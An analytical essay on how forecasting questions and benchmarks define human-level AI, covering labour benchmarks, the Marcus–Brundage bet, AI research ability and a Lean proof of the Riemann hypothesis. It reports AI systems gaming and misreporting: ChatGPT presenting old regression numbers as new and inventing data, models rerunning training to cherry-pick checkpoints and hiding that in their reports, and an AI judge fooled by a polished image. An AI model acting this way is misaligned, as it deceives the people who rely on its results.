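*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, mostly for clients on the platform Upwork, whereas GDPval's assignments were written for the test. The projects include 3D modelling, architecture, video, music and data analysis. Each consists of a brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. For one project, a freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. The average project took 29 hours and cost about $630.

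Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. To pass, the AI's work has to satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's does. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate. Real clients might be less strict, since some would accept a slightly worse logo at a hundredth of the price.

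In October 2025 the best system, an agent called Manus, passed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. These were mostly cheap projects, worth $1,720 of a total of about $144,000, or 1.2% by value. Many failures were basic. About 36% of the AI deliverables were incomplete and 18% contained corrupted files. One typical failure was an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes.

Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported the jump on 6 July, with a top figure of 16.1%. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) cites the company's figures of 41.3% for that model, about 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. On 240 projects, 41.3% is about 99 passes,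 compared with six a year earlier.

Some of the early rise came from better testing conditions, so a low score in 2025 partly reflected the set-up. Brand and Burnham report that the first models had a one-hour limit and little of the software they needed. The summer tests allowed up to 24 hours and provided more than 30 professional applications, along with a second AI agent that criticised the work before submission.

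The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. It had tuned the judge to match human verdicts on older models, but GPT-5.5 scored 17.9% with the AI judge and 6.3% with human evaluators. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the actual 3D model was crude and had no textures. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice. Anyone writing a forecasting question on this benchmark should require human evaluation, because switching to the AI judge would have nearly tripled GPT-5.5's score.

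Human verdicts may also become less consistent. Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time in the first tests, but two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, because they would both reject almost everything. Agreement will be better evidence of consistency now that AI systems pass a substantial share of projects.

### APEX and Agents' Last Exam

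APEX, short for AI Productivity Index, is a family of tests from the company Mercor. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with 400 cases, divided equally among the work of investment banking associates, management consultants, lawyers at large firms and primary care doctors. GPT-5 had the highest score, 67.0%.

APEX-Agents is much harder because the AI has to find the relevant information itself. For *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) had bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers write 480 tasks that take an expert about two hours on average. The AI works in folders that also contain duplicates and half-finished files from unrelated projects. According to *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026), a run passes only if a strict grader accepts the finished analysis or memo against a list of private criteria. The grader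 is an AI model, which is more defensible here than on the Remote Labor Index because about 90% of the answers are text and the criteria are mostly factual. Gemini 3 Flash led with 24.0% in January 2026, and Opus 4.6 reached 30% the following month.

A third APEX test, on software engineering, shows that even a model's name may not be specific enough for a forecasting question. After Anthropic re-released Fable 5 in summer 2026, the model scored 54.8%, about ten points lower than at its launch in June. Mercor attributes the fall to a new safety filter, which redirected some harmless programming requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Results on professional-services tasks barely changed.

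*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers the most fields of the four. More than 250 experts submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks, and these were turned into 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. About 90% of the tasks are kept private to prevent leaks. In most cases a program marks the work by comparing it with the expert's own result. Many tasks also have a condition that the AI must meet before it can earn any marks. For example, instructions for a cutting machine score zero if the tool would collide with something, however accurate the finished part would have been.

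Automatic marking limits the kind of work that the test can include. Sun and colleagues would reject "design a role-playing game with monsters" because it has no defined correct answer. They would accept a request to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the copy's maps and characters with the original's. Reproducing a game may take as much technical skill as designing one, but it doesn't require deciding what would make the game worth playing.

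The best system in the June 2026 paper, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, earned full marks on 24.0% of the public tasks. No system completed more than one of the 38 tasks in the hardest group. By September OpenAI was reporting 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, according to AGI Society, which did not specify whether this was the share of tasks with full marks or the average mark. The improvement since June is about 35 points if it was the share with full marks, but only about 17 if it was the average mark, because GPT-5.5 averaged about 42%.

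### Why the same model can look expert and weak

The table shows scores from different months, so it is not a reliable ranking of the benchmarks by difficulty. The figures for GDPval and APEX-Agents are probably the most out of date.

| Benchmark | Work | Comparison with people | First best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 assignments in 44 occupations | Experts compare AI and professional work blind | 47.6% (October 2025) | 74% (February 2026) |
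| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | Three evaluators compare AI work with the freelancer's | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law | An AI grader applies criteria written by professionals | 24.0% (January 2026) | 30% (February 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | 1,490 tasks in 55 fields | Programs compare AI work with an expert's result | 24.0% with full marks (June 2026) | 59.3%, measure unclear (September 2026) |

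It is fairer to compare one model's results across several tests. GPT-5 scored 67.0% on the 400 APEX cases, had a 39.0% win rate on GDPval and passed 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index. The model's general intelligence was the same in each test, so the differences must come from the tasks and the marking.

The type of output explains much of the gap. Most GDPval assignments involve research and writing, which suit a language model, whereas the Remote Labor Index includes many projects in video, sound and 3D design. Length matters less than one might expect. Models did worse on longer GDPval assignments, but on the Remote Labor Index the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as the freelancer's hours rose. Many models still cannot transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but a model may finish a long programming job in a few minutes.

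All-or-nothing marking also lowers scores sharply. Suppose a memo has ten criteria and a system meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. Its average mark will be 90%, but it will meet all ten in only about 35% of memos. On the easiest group of tasks in Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 in Codex had an average mark of 64.7% and full marks on 38.1%. Neither figure is the "true" score. A missing heading rules out full marks just as a wrong legal conclusion does, although only the wrong conclusion would worry a client. *OfficeTown* (2026) describes a possible compromise, in which experts separate critical failures, which make work unusable, from major ones, which only reduce its value.

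Task selection also affects scores. Mercor's reviewers used AI models to make the APEX-Agents tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how far this made the tasks unrepresentative of ordinary work. The harness, which is the software that connects a model to its tools, can also change scores on the same tasks. In Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.4 earned full marks on 7.2% of tasks in the Codex harness but 20.5% in OpenClaw.

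These choices can easily change a forecast question's resolution date by a year. A question titled "When will AI do 40% of professional tasks?" could reasonably have been based on either GDPval or the Remote Labor Index. If it resolved when AI first scored 40%, it would have done so by October 2025 on GDPval and about a year later on the Remote Labor Index.

### One legal problem, three markers

One APEX-Agents task is to determine whether the data exposed in a breach count as personal data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The same legal problem could appear in an exam, a memo or a complete client matter.

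In the examination, candidates read a short paragraph about a retailer that has leaked a list of customer numbers and delivery addresses, then choose the correct one of four statements about the list. Every fact in the paragraph is true and relevant, and candidates can tell from the question that the issue is data protection.

In the memo version, the AI receives a folder with information about the breach and articles on the GDPR, mixed with another client's files and privacy laws from outside the EU. It has to find out what leaked, choose the right law and explain its conclusion. A system that would pass the examination can fail here by relying on the wrong client's file. The memo succeeds if it meets the grader's criteria. Nobody checks whether the client understood it or most needed this question answered.

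The complete matter might start with a phone call from a manager who says only that a supplier has lost a laptop. The lawyer has to find out whose data were on it and realise that the client may have just 72 hours to notify the regulator. The manager might prefer to keep quiet, and the supplier might admit on the third day that it lost two laptops. An AI system could write an excellent memo on the first laptop and still fail the client by missing the deadline.

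Success is much harder to define for the third version. The regulator's decision is a poor test, because a client may be fined despite good advice or escape a fine despite bad advice. A better marker might be based on 60 comparable matters, with half assigned at random to an AI system and half to lawyers in their first three years of practice. Experienced partners would read the complete files without knowing who had handled them. The AI would succeed if the partners approved at least as many of its files as of the lawyers' files, and found no more errors in them that seriously harmed a client.

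The question writer also has to decide who signs the advice. Many countries reserve some legal work for qualified lawyers, so if the question required the AI to act alone, the answer might depend on when the law changed. To measure ability instead, the rules could let a qualified lawyer sign everything and count any substantive correction as a failure.

### Tasks and jobs

A job includes deciding which tasks need doing, getting information from colleagues, changing plans when the facts change, and taking responsibility for the result. Designers of task benchmarks acknowledge that their benchmarks leave out much of this. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded work that depends on talking to other people or on much unwritten knowledge. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that needed a team or conversations with the client, and warn that a system with a perfect score could still be worse than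 people at that work.

Some evidence suggests that the omissions make AI look more capable than it is. OpenAI rewrote an early set of GDPval requests to leave out details such as where to find the data and how to format the result, which cut their average length to 42% of the original. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter requests, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, and the experiment doesn't show how newer models would do.

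More recently, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. Epoch is only one research organisation, and its work may be unusually demanding, but this is direct evidence that the best models of November 2026 could do very well on benchmarks and still fall short in an actual workplace.

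Benchmark designers have responded by adding some of what was missing. Unclear and misleading information is the easiest part to add. AutomationBench has 600 public workflows across 47 simulated business applications, and *ShellBench* (2026) notes that AutomationBench's designers planted misleading records and included company rules that the AI has to follow. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench. In another benchmark, ThinkingBox-Bench, a simulated customer holds private information that the AI has to ask for.

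Other tests use work that continues over time. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes a benchmark of connected assignments, where lessons from one can help with the next, and another called ClawMark, where the contents of simulated services change during a workflow lasting several days. These features bring the tests closer to the lawyer's second laptop. But more realistic tests may leave more room for argument about whether the AI passed. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that tasks written by experts specify their requirements most precisely, while those built from whole workspaces reproduce more of what happens when one person delegates work to another.

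The newer tests therefore address part of the objection, because they can show whether a system asks sensible questions or notices that the facts have changed. They still mostly leave out responsibility, since a simulated client can't lose money, complain to a regulator or refuse to come back. But responsibility depends on more than ability. In its research on the labour market, Anthropic gives the example of authorising prescription refills, which a language model could in theory speed up but which the company had not seen its Claude models doing. It lists legal constraints, specialised software and the need for human checks among the possible reasons for such gaps.

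Brand and Burnham expect AI systems with high scores to change jobs before replacing them, with people spending less time producing documents and more time planning, delegating and checking. This is plausible for the lawyer too. If AI drafted every memo, a firm would still need someone to call the client, but it might hire fewer graduates, and a task benchmark doesn't measure how many fewer.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

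A bet agreed on 30 December 2024 uses a much shorter and more ambitious list, with ten tasks. The bet is between Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

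At 10:1 stakes, Brundage needed to be about 91% sure of winning for the bet to be worthwhile in purely financial terms. Marcus needed only to believe that Brundage's chance was lower than that, so we can't infer his exact estimate from the odds. When 54 people had answered Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, their combined forecast was an 83% chance that Marcus would win.

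A panel of judges, chosen by mutual agreement, will decide the outcome and may take months to do so. They must decide whether each task is technically feasible with modest resources, which Marcus and Brundage suggest could be $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task can therefore count even if nobody has attempted it, which avoids the problem with Metaculus's parity examination. The systems may be adapted to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not qualify.

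The assessments in this table are for late 2026, and the judges could reasonably disagree with several of them.

| Task | Position in late 2026 | What the judges have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and explain its characters and plot twist | Plausibly done | Whether the AI understands the humour |
| 2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Plausibly done | How many mistakes "reliably" allows |
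| 3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality, without obvious inventions | Plausibly done | Factual accuracy and some taste |
| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Plausibly done | How many games to try |
| 5. Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Plausibly done | Who has to find them persuasive |
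| 6. Reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a plain description or by talking to a non-expert | Uncertain | How to show that there are no bugs |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-caliber fiction and non-fiction books with little or no human help | Uncertain | Mostly taste |
| 8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human help | Uncertain | Mostly taste |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries with little or no human help | Possibly done | Importance, field and human involvement |
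| 10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | Plausibly done | Success on papers from different areas |

The evidence is strongest for the last task. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that the models had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A later clarification to the bet suggests requiring an AI to succeed on all 20 of a set of papers from different areas, so one proof, however difficult, wouldn't be enough. For the video game task, GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar games quickly, although those environments are much simpler than most commercial games.

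A clerk can check whether every case cited in a legal brief exists, and practising lawyers can compare AI and human briefs without knowing which is which, as in GDPval. The programming task is harder to judge because of the words "reliably" and "bug-free". Testing can reveal bugs but seldom proves that none remain, and few human programmers could promise 10,000 lines without a bug.

Brundage wins only if AI succeeds at eight or more of the ten tasks. Only seven are more checkable, so it must succeed at one or more of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel items. If each of the seven had a 90% chance of success, each of the other three had a 30% chance, and all ten were independent, Brundage would win about 40% of the time. The tasks aren't independent, since a stronger model would probably do better at most of them, but the estimate shows that the eight-of-ten rule is demanding even for someone optimistic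 about AI.

The Nobel item may be the most promising of the three. AGI Society reports that an internal OpenAI model generated a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that OpenAI then used GPT-6 Astra to formalise and verify it. Anthropic's announcement credits the company's new models with solving two open problems in the physics of black holes. But there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and the judges would have to decide whether solving a well-known problem is "paradigm-shifting" and how much people had helped.

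For the books and screenplays, "caliber" presumably means that the work only has to be good enough to win, since excellent books miss out on a Pulitzer every year. The judges could ask experienced jurors to read unpublished manuscripts by AI systems and by previous finalists without knowing which were which, and require the AI manuscripts to do at least as well on average. The jurors would probably disagree a lot, since GDPval's experts agreed only 71% of the time about ordinary business documents. A large enough panel would make the result reasonably fair, but Marcus and Brundage left the choice of method to their judges, so anyone forecasting the bet also has to forecast the judges' taste.

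## Using original research as the marker

The Nobel item in Marcus and Brundage's bet sets a standard that almost no graduate reaches, and universities expect much less of their research students. A master's thesis shows that the student can carry out a research project competently, and a doctoral thesis also has to add something new to its field. A question writer could say that AI has done this work when an examiner passes its thesis, when a conference accepts its paper, when it matches a human result it has never seen, or when it proves an open conjecture. By December 2026 AI had proved an open conjecture, which sounds like the hardest of these tests, but it had matched unseen human results only on problems that came with a clear score.

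### A thesis that passes

In autumn 2024, three lecturers who also examine master's theses at Oslo Metropolitan University used ChatGPT to produce two papers like those their health science students submit. *Evaluating a Large Language Model's Ability to Synthesize a Health Science Master's Thesis* (Joranger, Lafontan and Brevik, 2025) describes one paper based on seven interviews and another based on statistical analysis, using interviews and data that ChatGPT invented. The interview paper took about two and a half hours in total, and the statistical paper took three and a half hours, plus 16 hours to fabricate the dataset.

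The lecturers judged that both papers would pass despite serious faults. They suspected that seven of the interview paper's 11 references were fake, and doubted that the paper would pass if an examiner noticed. In the statistical paper, nine of the 28 correlations were wrong. When the lecturers asked for a regression with a correction for uneven variance, ChatGPT presented the old numbers as new results. They thought a student could still pass with those errors, but at a lower grade. Examiners at their university don't normally rerun a student's analysis, so they might miss the errors.

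This is weak evidence that an independent examiner would pass an AI-written thesis, because the people who graded the papers had also made them, choosing the research methods and guiding ChatGPT chapter by chapter. Models from late 2026 would very probably make fewer of these mistakes. But the study shows how easily AI could meet a loosely worded marker. ChatGPT invented its data instead of finding and interviewing seven people, which is much of the work in an interview study.

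A pass is also a low standard, because supervisors seldom let students submit work that is likely to fail. If 95% of human theses pass, an AI system could write noticeably worse theses than the average student and still usually pass. A stricter question would require real data and compare the grades that AI and student theses received from examiners who reran the main analysis and didn't know which theses were which. Joranger and colleagues recommend oral examinations for students, who have probably learned how to do a regression if they can explain one. Oral examinations would be less informative about AI, because ChatGPT confidently presented a regression that it hadn't run.

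### A paper that a conference accepts

Conference reviewers usually don't know who wrote a paper, so their judgments avoid one weakness of the Oslo study. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two early successes. The AI Scientist-v2 system produced three papers for a workshop, a smaller side event, at the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the system's developers withdrew it as they had agreed beforehand. The company Intology reported that the main ACL conference on language technology had accepted a paper by its Zochi system, although people helped to prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

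The workshop result is less impressive than it sounds. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) gives the workshop's acceptance rate as 70%. At that rate, three average papers would have had a 97% chance of at least one acceptance, and about two would have been accepted on average.

Even at the main conferences, a single acceptance depends heavily on luck. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can exploit this by submitting many papers and reporting only the successes. If each paper has a 5% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted. A forecasting question should therefore require developers to register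 every submission in advance, and should set a minimum acceptance rate.

AI reviewers would be cheaper but are not yet a good substitute for human reviewers. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) warns against relying only on scores from one such tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the same tool recommended accepting early drafts of papers that human experts rejected.

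### What the authorship clause requires

The Metaculus question *Will a paper with an AI as an author be published* covers the three main machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and has a deadline at the end of 2027. The forecast fell from 80% in November 2025 to 63% in June 2026, when 118 people had answered. Other factors explain the drop better than falling confidence in AI's research ability.

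Much of the fall could come from the deadline getting closer. In November 2025 about 25 months remained, and an 80% forecast left a 20% chance that the event wouldn't happen in that time. If the event's chance of happening is the same every month, the probability that it doesn't happen in the 18 months remaining in June is 0.2^(18/25), or about 31%. The forecast should then have fallen by 11 of the 17 points, to about 69%, without any bad news about AI.

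The byline may explain some of the rest. The title most naturally means that the conference has to publish a paper that lists an AI system as an author. Kalshi's *Will a paper with AI as an author be published in 2025?* (2025), a market on the same three conferences, made this explicit and excluded preprints. It resolved as no. Under such a rule, a paper researched and written entirely by AI would not count if it listed only a human author, but a paper written by people would count if they added an AI as a co-author, whatever it contributed, and the conference allowed it. Organisers could refuse an AI author however good its research was, because authors normally take responsibility for their work.

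At least one of these conferences has become stricter about AI writing. Backlist's *NeurIPS position paper track cracks down on AI-generated submissions* (2026) quotes a NeurIPS announcement that papers in the position paper track must be "substantially human-written". NeurIPS then ran 969 submissions to that track through a detector, which found AI-generated text in every section of 273 of them. The same detector had classed only 1% of accepted ICLR 2026 papers as AI-generated. The rule covers papers that argue for a position, so it doesn't directly stop anyone from submitting an AI system's experimental results. But it suggests that organisers are unlikely to welcome AI authors soon.

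Other forecasts also suggest that doubts about AI's ability are not the explanation. In February 2026, Manifold traders gave a 72% chance that more than one top machine-learning conference would accept an "AI generated" paper by 2028. The question's title doesn't mention authorship, and the figure was higher than Metaculus's 63%, even though the Metaculus question required only one conference. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the Metaculus median for an AI-written paper in a top-50 scientific journal moved from June 2029 to November 2027. The median for Metaculus's *When will a computer program be listed as an author*, which concerns the leading journal Annals of Mathematics, moved from May 2030 to December 2028, although only about 30 people had answered. Forecasters who doubted AI's research ability would be unlikely to have moved those dates earlier. The Annals question also requires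 a program to be listed as an author, so they apparently don't regard authorship rules as a permanent obstacle.

To measure ability, a question writer could ignore the byline and require the human authors to certify, for instance, that the AI chose the hypotheses, designed the experiments and wrote the paper without substantive correction.

### Matching a result that the AI has not seen

Kirgis and colleagues designed a test that avoids both the luck of blind review and the risk that the answer is already available to the model. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. An AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model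 use, separate credit for computing and full access to the web. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a conference.

The two papers received scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines, although nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the authors' own early ideas.

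The agents' judgement was much worse. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents abandoned ambitious ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the research. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar research failures, although that agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days.

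Two projects are a tiny sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the study's designers were also known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself out of control. Bias probably doesn't explain the result, because the agents' own automated reviewer never accepted a draft either. But that reviewer was never given a good paper, so it might have rejected those too.

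Epoch AI measured models' original research against SDPO, a training method published too recently for them to have learned it, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of GPU time, without internet access, to invent a method that would beat an existing one. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training and achieved only 15% when compared at equal training time. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. A forecast question with a 30% threshold would therefore have resolved differently depending on whether it required equal training time.

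Both models also made their results look better by repeating near-identical training runs. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will average about 1.5 points above the true level. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its report, and Sol left its own out altogether. A question of this type should require independent researchers to rerun the final method a fixed number of times and use the average score.

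A model can also raise its score by remembering a result instead of discovering it. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it evidently remembered from training. It still fell short of the original, and so did Fable 5.1, which tried to implement SDPO and gave up. Carrying out the research was therefore difficult even for models that knew the idea. Because models can remember published work, a hidden result is useful only until it enters the next models' training data. A forecasting question that runs for several years would need a steady supply of unpublished research, and authors willing to wait before publishing it.

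### Beating experts at experiments with a clear score

AI does much better when it knows exactly what it has to improve. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested AI systems and 24 human experts on eight machine-learning problems. The model or person decided which experiments to run, and a separate AI programmer carried them out, so coding skill made little difference. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on one H100 chip. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best human attempt became the baseline.

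The main result compares the computing time an expert and the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the baseline, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It had to beat the strongest person on each problem, which is harder than beating a typical researcher or any one of the 24. An Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

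This is strong evidence of skill at planning and interpreting experiments, but people had already chosen the problems and defined success. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested Opus 5.0, an earlier model, with the scoring rule hidden on four problems, and its score fell from 1.12 times the expert baseline to 0.54 times. Four problems are too few for a statistically significant result, and the comparison may be unfair to the model because the experts always had the rule. Still, a drop is what one would expect from the failures in Kirgis and colleagues' study.

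None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, and none of the human solutions did either. About 72% of the human solutions combined known methods, 20% adjusted existing recipes and 8% modified a known component. People and AI systems could both do well on these problems without inventing anything, so the test cannot show whether AI is less inventive than human researchers.

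A newer benchmark leaves more decisions to the AI. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reported in November that five models scored below the target on 25 machine-learning research challenges, in which agents had 12 hours to develop their own experiments and measures of success.

### Proving an open conjecture

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof the next day. If a question's marker was a proof of a famous open conjecture, AI had met it.

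The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step, so nobody could have read it that quickly. Volunteers relied on four checks instead. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people confirmed that the code compiled without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge's code proved matched the one in Mathlib. Several separately written programs checked the whole chain of reasoning. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports another set of checks, which also confirmed a more general version of the result.

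An examiner who passes a thesis has to trust the student about many things, such as whether the interviews it reports took place. In this case, people didn't have to trust Alpöge or Claude and only had to judge whether the formal statement matched what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.

A vaguer marker would be much easier to meet. Mathematicians have posed thousands of conjectures, and some are open mainly because few people have tried them, so a very minor result could satisfy "proves an open conjecture". The question should name the conjecture, or a short list, before anyone starts, and say how much human help is acceptable. Alpöge is an expert in the field, and *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) warns that even a generic prompt can hide human expertise in choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the answer.

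Extra conditions in a forecasting question can delay its resolution long after the proof exists. In January 2025, the median Metaculus forecast was March 2034 for an AI "operating independently" to settle a Millennium Prize Problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came more than seven years before that date. But the question also required publication in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal, and Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines of Lean*, points out that Alpöge released code without a paper. Alpöge's involvement may also mean that the AI was not "operating independently".

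Someone still has to explain the proof to human readers. Rubinstein's guide, written with the help of several AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen statements it didn't prove. A doctoral student who handed in only the code would probably fail, even though the result would be among the most important in the history of mathematics.

### Why the mathematical marker came first

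With a reliable checker, an AI system can be useful even if very few of its attempts succeed. Suppose a system makes 5,000 attempts at a problem and 0.1% are correct. A perfect checker will accept those five and reject the rest. A human reviewer who wrongly accepts 1% of bad work would pass the five along with about 50 failures, so about ten of every 11 accepted answers would be wrong. Checking each attempt by hand would also take years, whereas a computer can reject a broken proof automatically. Developers can also use the checker's results to train a model.

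Nobody has an equivalent checker for open-ended experiments. A computer can confirm that the code ran and that the table matches the data, but not that the data tested the idea fairly. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, one agent tried a few ways of detecting unfamiliar data, failed, and argued that no method would work. The reviewer Viet Nguyen called this "a huge leap". Making that objection requires knowing what else a good researcher would have tried, and experts often disagree on such matters. Anthropic built a benchmark from researchers' preferences between pairs of safety research proposals. Although it selected cases where people tended to agree, it estimated that researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers only 77% of the time.

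The important difference is therefore whether a problem has a dependable test of success, not whether it is mathematical or experimental. AI beat the experts on TasteVal's problems, which are experimental. Mathematicians have no computer program for judging which conjectures are worth stating or which new theory will be fruitful.

Some of the gap may also come from unequal conditions. Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents worked almost alone. Those agents used models from earlier in the year, and the best models' efficiency on TasteVal has doubled about every three months since December 2025. An expert working closely with a model from late 2026 might well produce a publishable experimental paper, which would meet a marker for joint work but not one for an AI working alone.

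These results matter most for definitions of human-level AI that require original research in all disciplines. The Riemann proof meets that requirement for mathematics, at least for solving stated problems, but it doesn't bring forward the date for history or anthropology, where a panel of scholars would have to decide whether an interpretation was new and convincing. In some fields the research is also slow. If an AI system designed an excellent clinical trial in 2027 and patients needed three years of follow-up, nobody could confirm the result before 2030, so the date for "all disciplines" would partly depend on how long the trial takes.

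## Setting the level of performance, reliability and cost

Changing "all disciplines" to "most disciplines" in a forecasting question could make the forecast date years earlier. Every definition of human-level AI involves choices like this. The question writer has to decide which people the AI must match, on what share of tasks, and whether strength in one field can make up for weakness in another. The writer also has to set a success rate, a task length and a cost limit. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how far each choice moves the date.

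### Which people the AI has to match

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework, published in 2023, compares AI systems with skilled adults. A "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*). The general AI systems of about 2024 reached only the lowest level, "Emerging".

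The word "skilled" matters because most adults have never tried most professional tasks. An AI system could write a better contract than the median adult and still be useless to a law firm. The AI researcher Richard Ngo similarly argues in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) that beating "most humans" at chess or programming isn't well defined.

How much the percentile matters depends on how fast AI crosses the human range. If skilled people's scores follow a bell curve and AI improves by one standard deviation a year, it would reach the 90th percentile about 15 months after the 50th, and the 99th about a year after that. If it improved three times as fast, it would go from the 50th to the 99th in about nine months. Ngo doubts that the exact threshold for experts will make much difference, which would be right at the faster rate but not at the slower one.

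"Better than all humans" is an imprecise standard because the level of the best human depends on the size of the profession. If skill follows the same bell curve in both, the best person in a profession of 10,000 would typically be 3.8 standard deviations above the average, compared with 4.8 in a profession of a million. The writer should also say whether the AI has to beat the best all-rounder or the best specialist in each field. In a 2023 prediction about business plans, Ngo chose the all-rounder, so the AI only had to outperform any one person across many kinds of business.

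High percentiles are hard to measure. If researchers test 24 randomly chosen skilled people, there is only a 21% chance that any of them is above the true 99th percentile. They would need about 300 people for a 95% chance, and would have to repeat the test for every task. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on DeepMind's levels, criticizes existing efforts for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. A forecasting question that requires "99th percentile" performance without naming a measured group may never have an answer.

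### What share of tasks

*Levels of AGI* requires a general system to reach the percentile on "most tasks", which need not include physical ones. Read literally, "most" could mean 51%. The framework also has only two categories of breadth, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this and proposed five degrees of generality instead.

Suppose AI learns to do the various tasks in graduate jobs at different times, and the dates are normally distributed with a mean at the start of 2028 and a standard deviation of four years.

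| Share of tasks AI can do | Date in the invented example |
|---|---|
| 50% | Start of 2028 |
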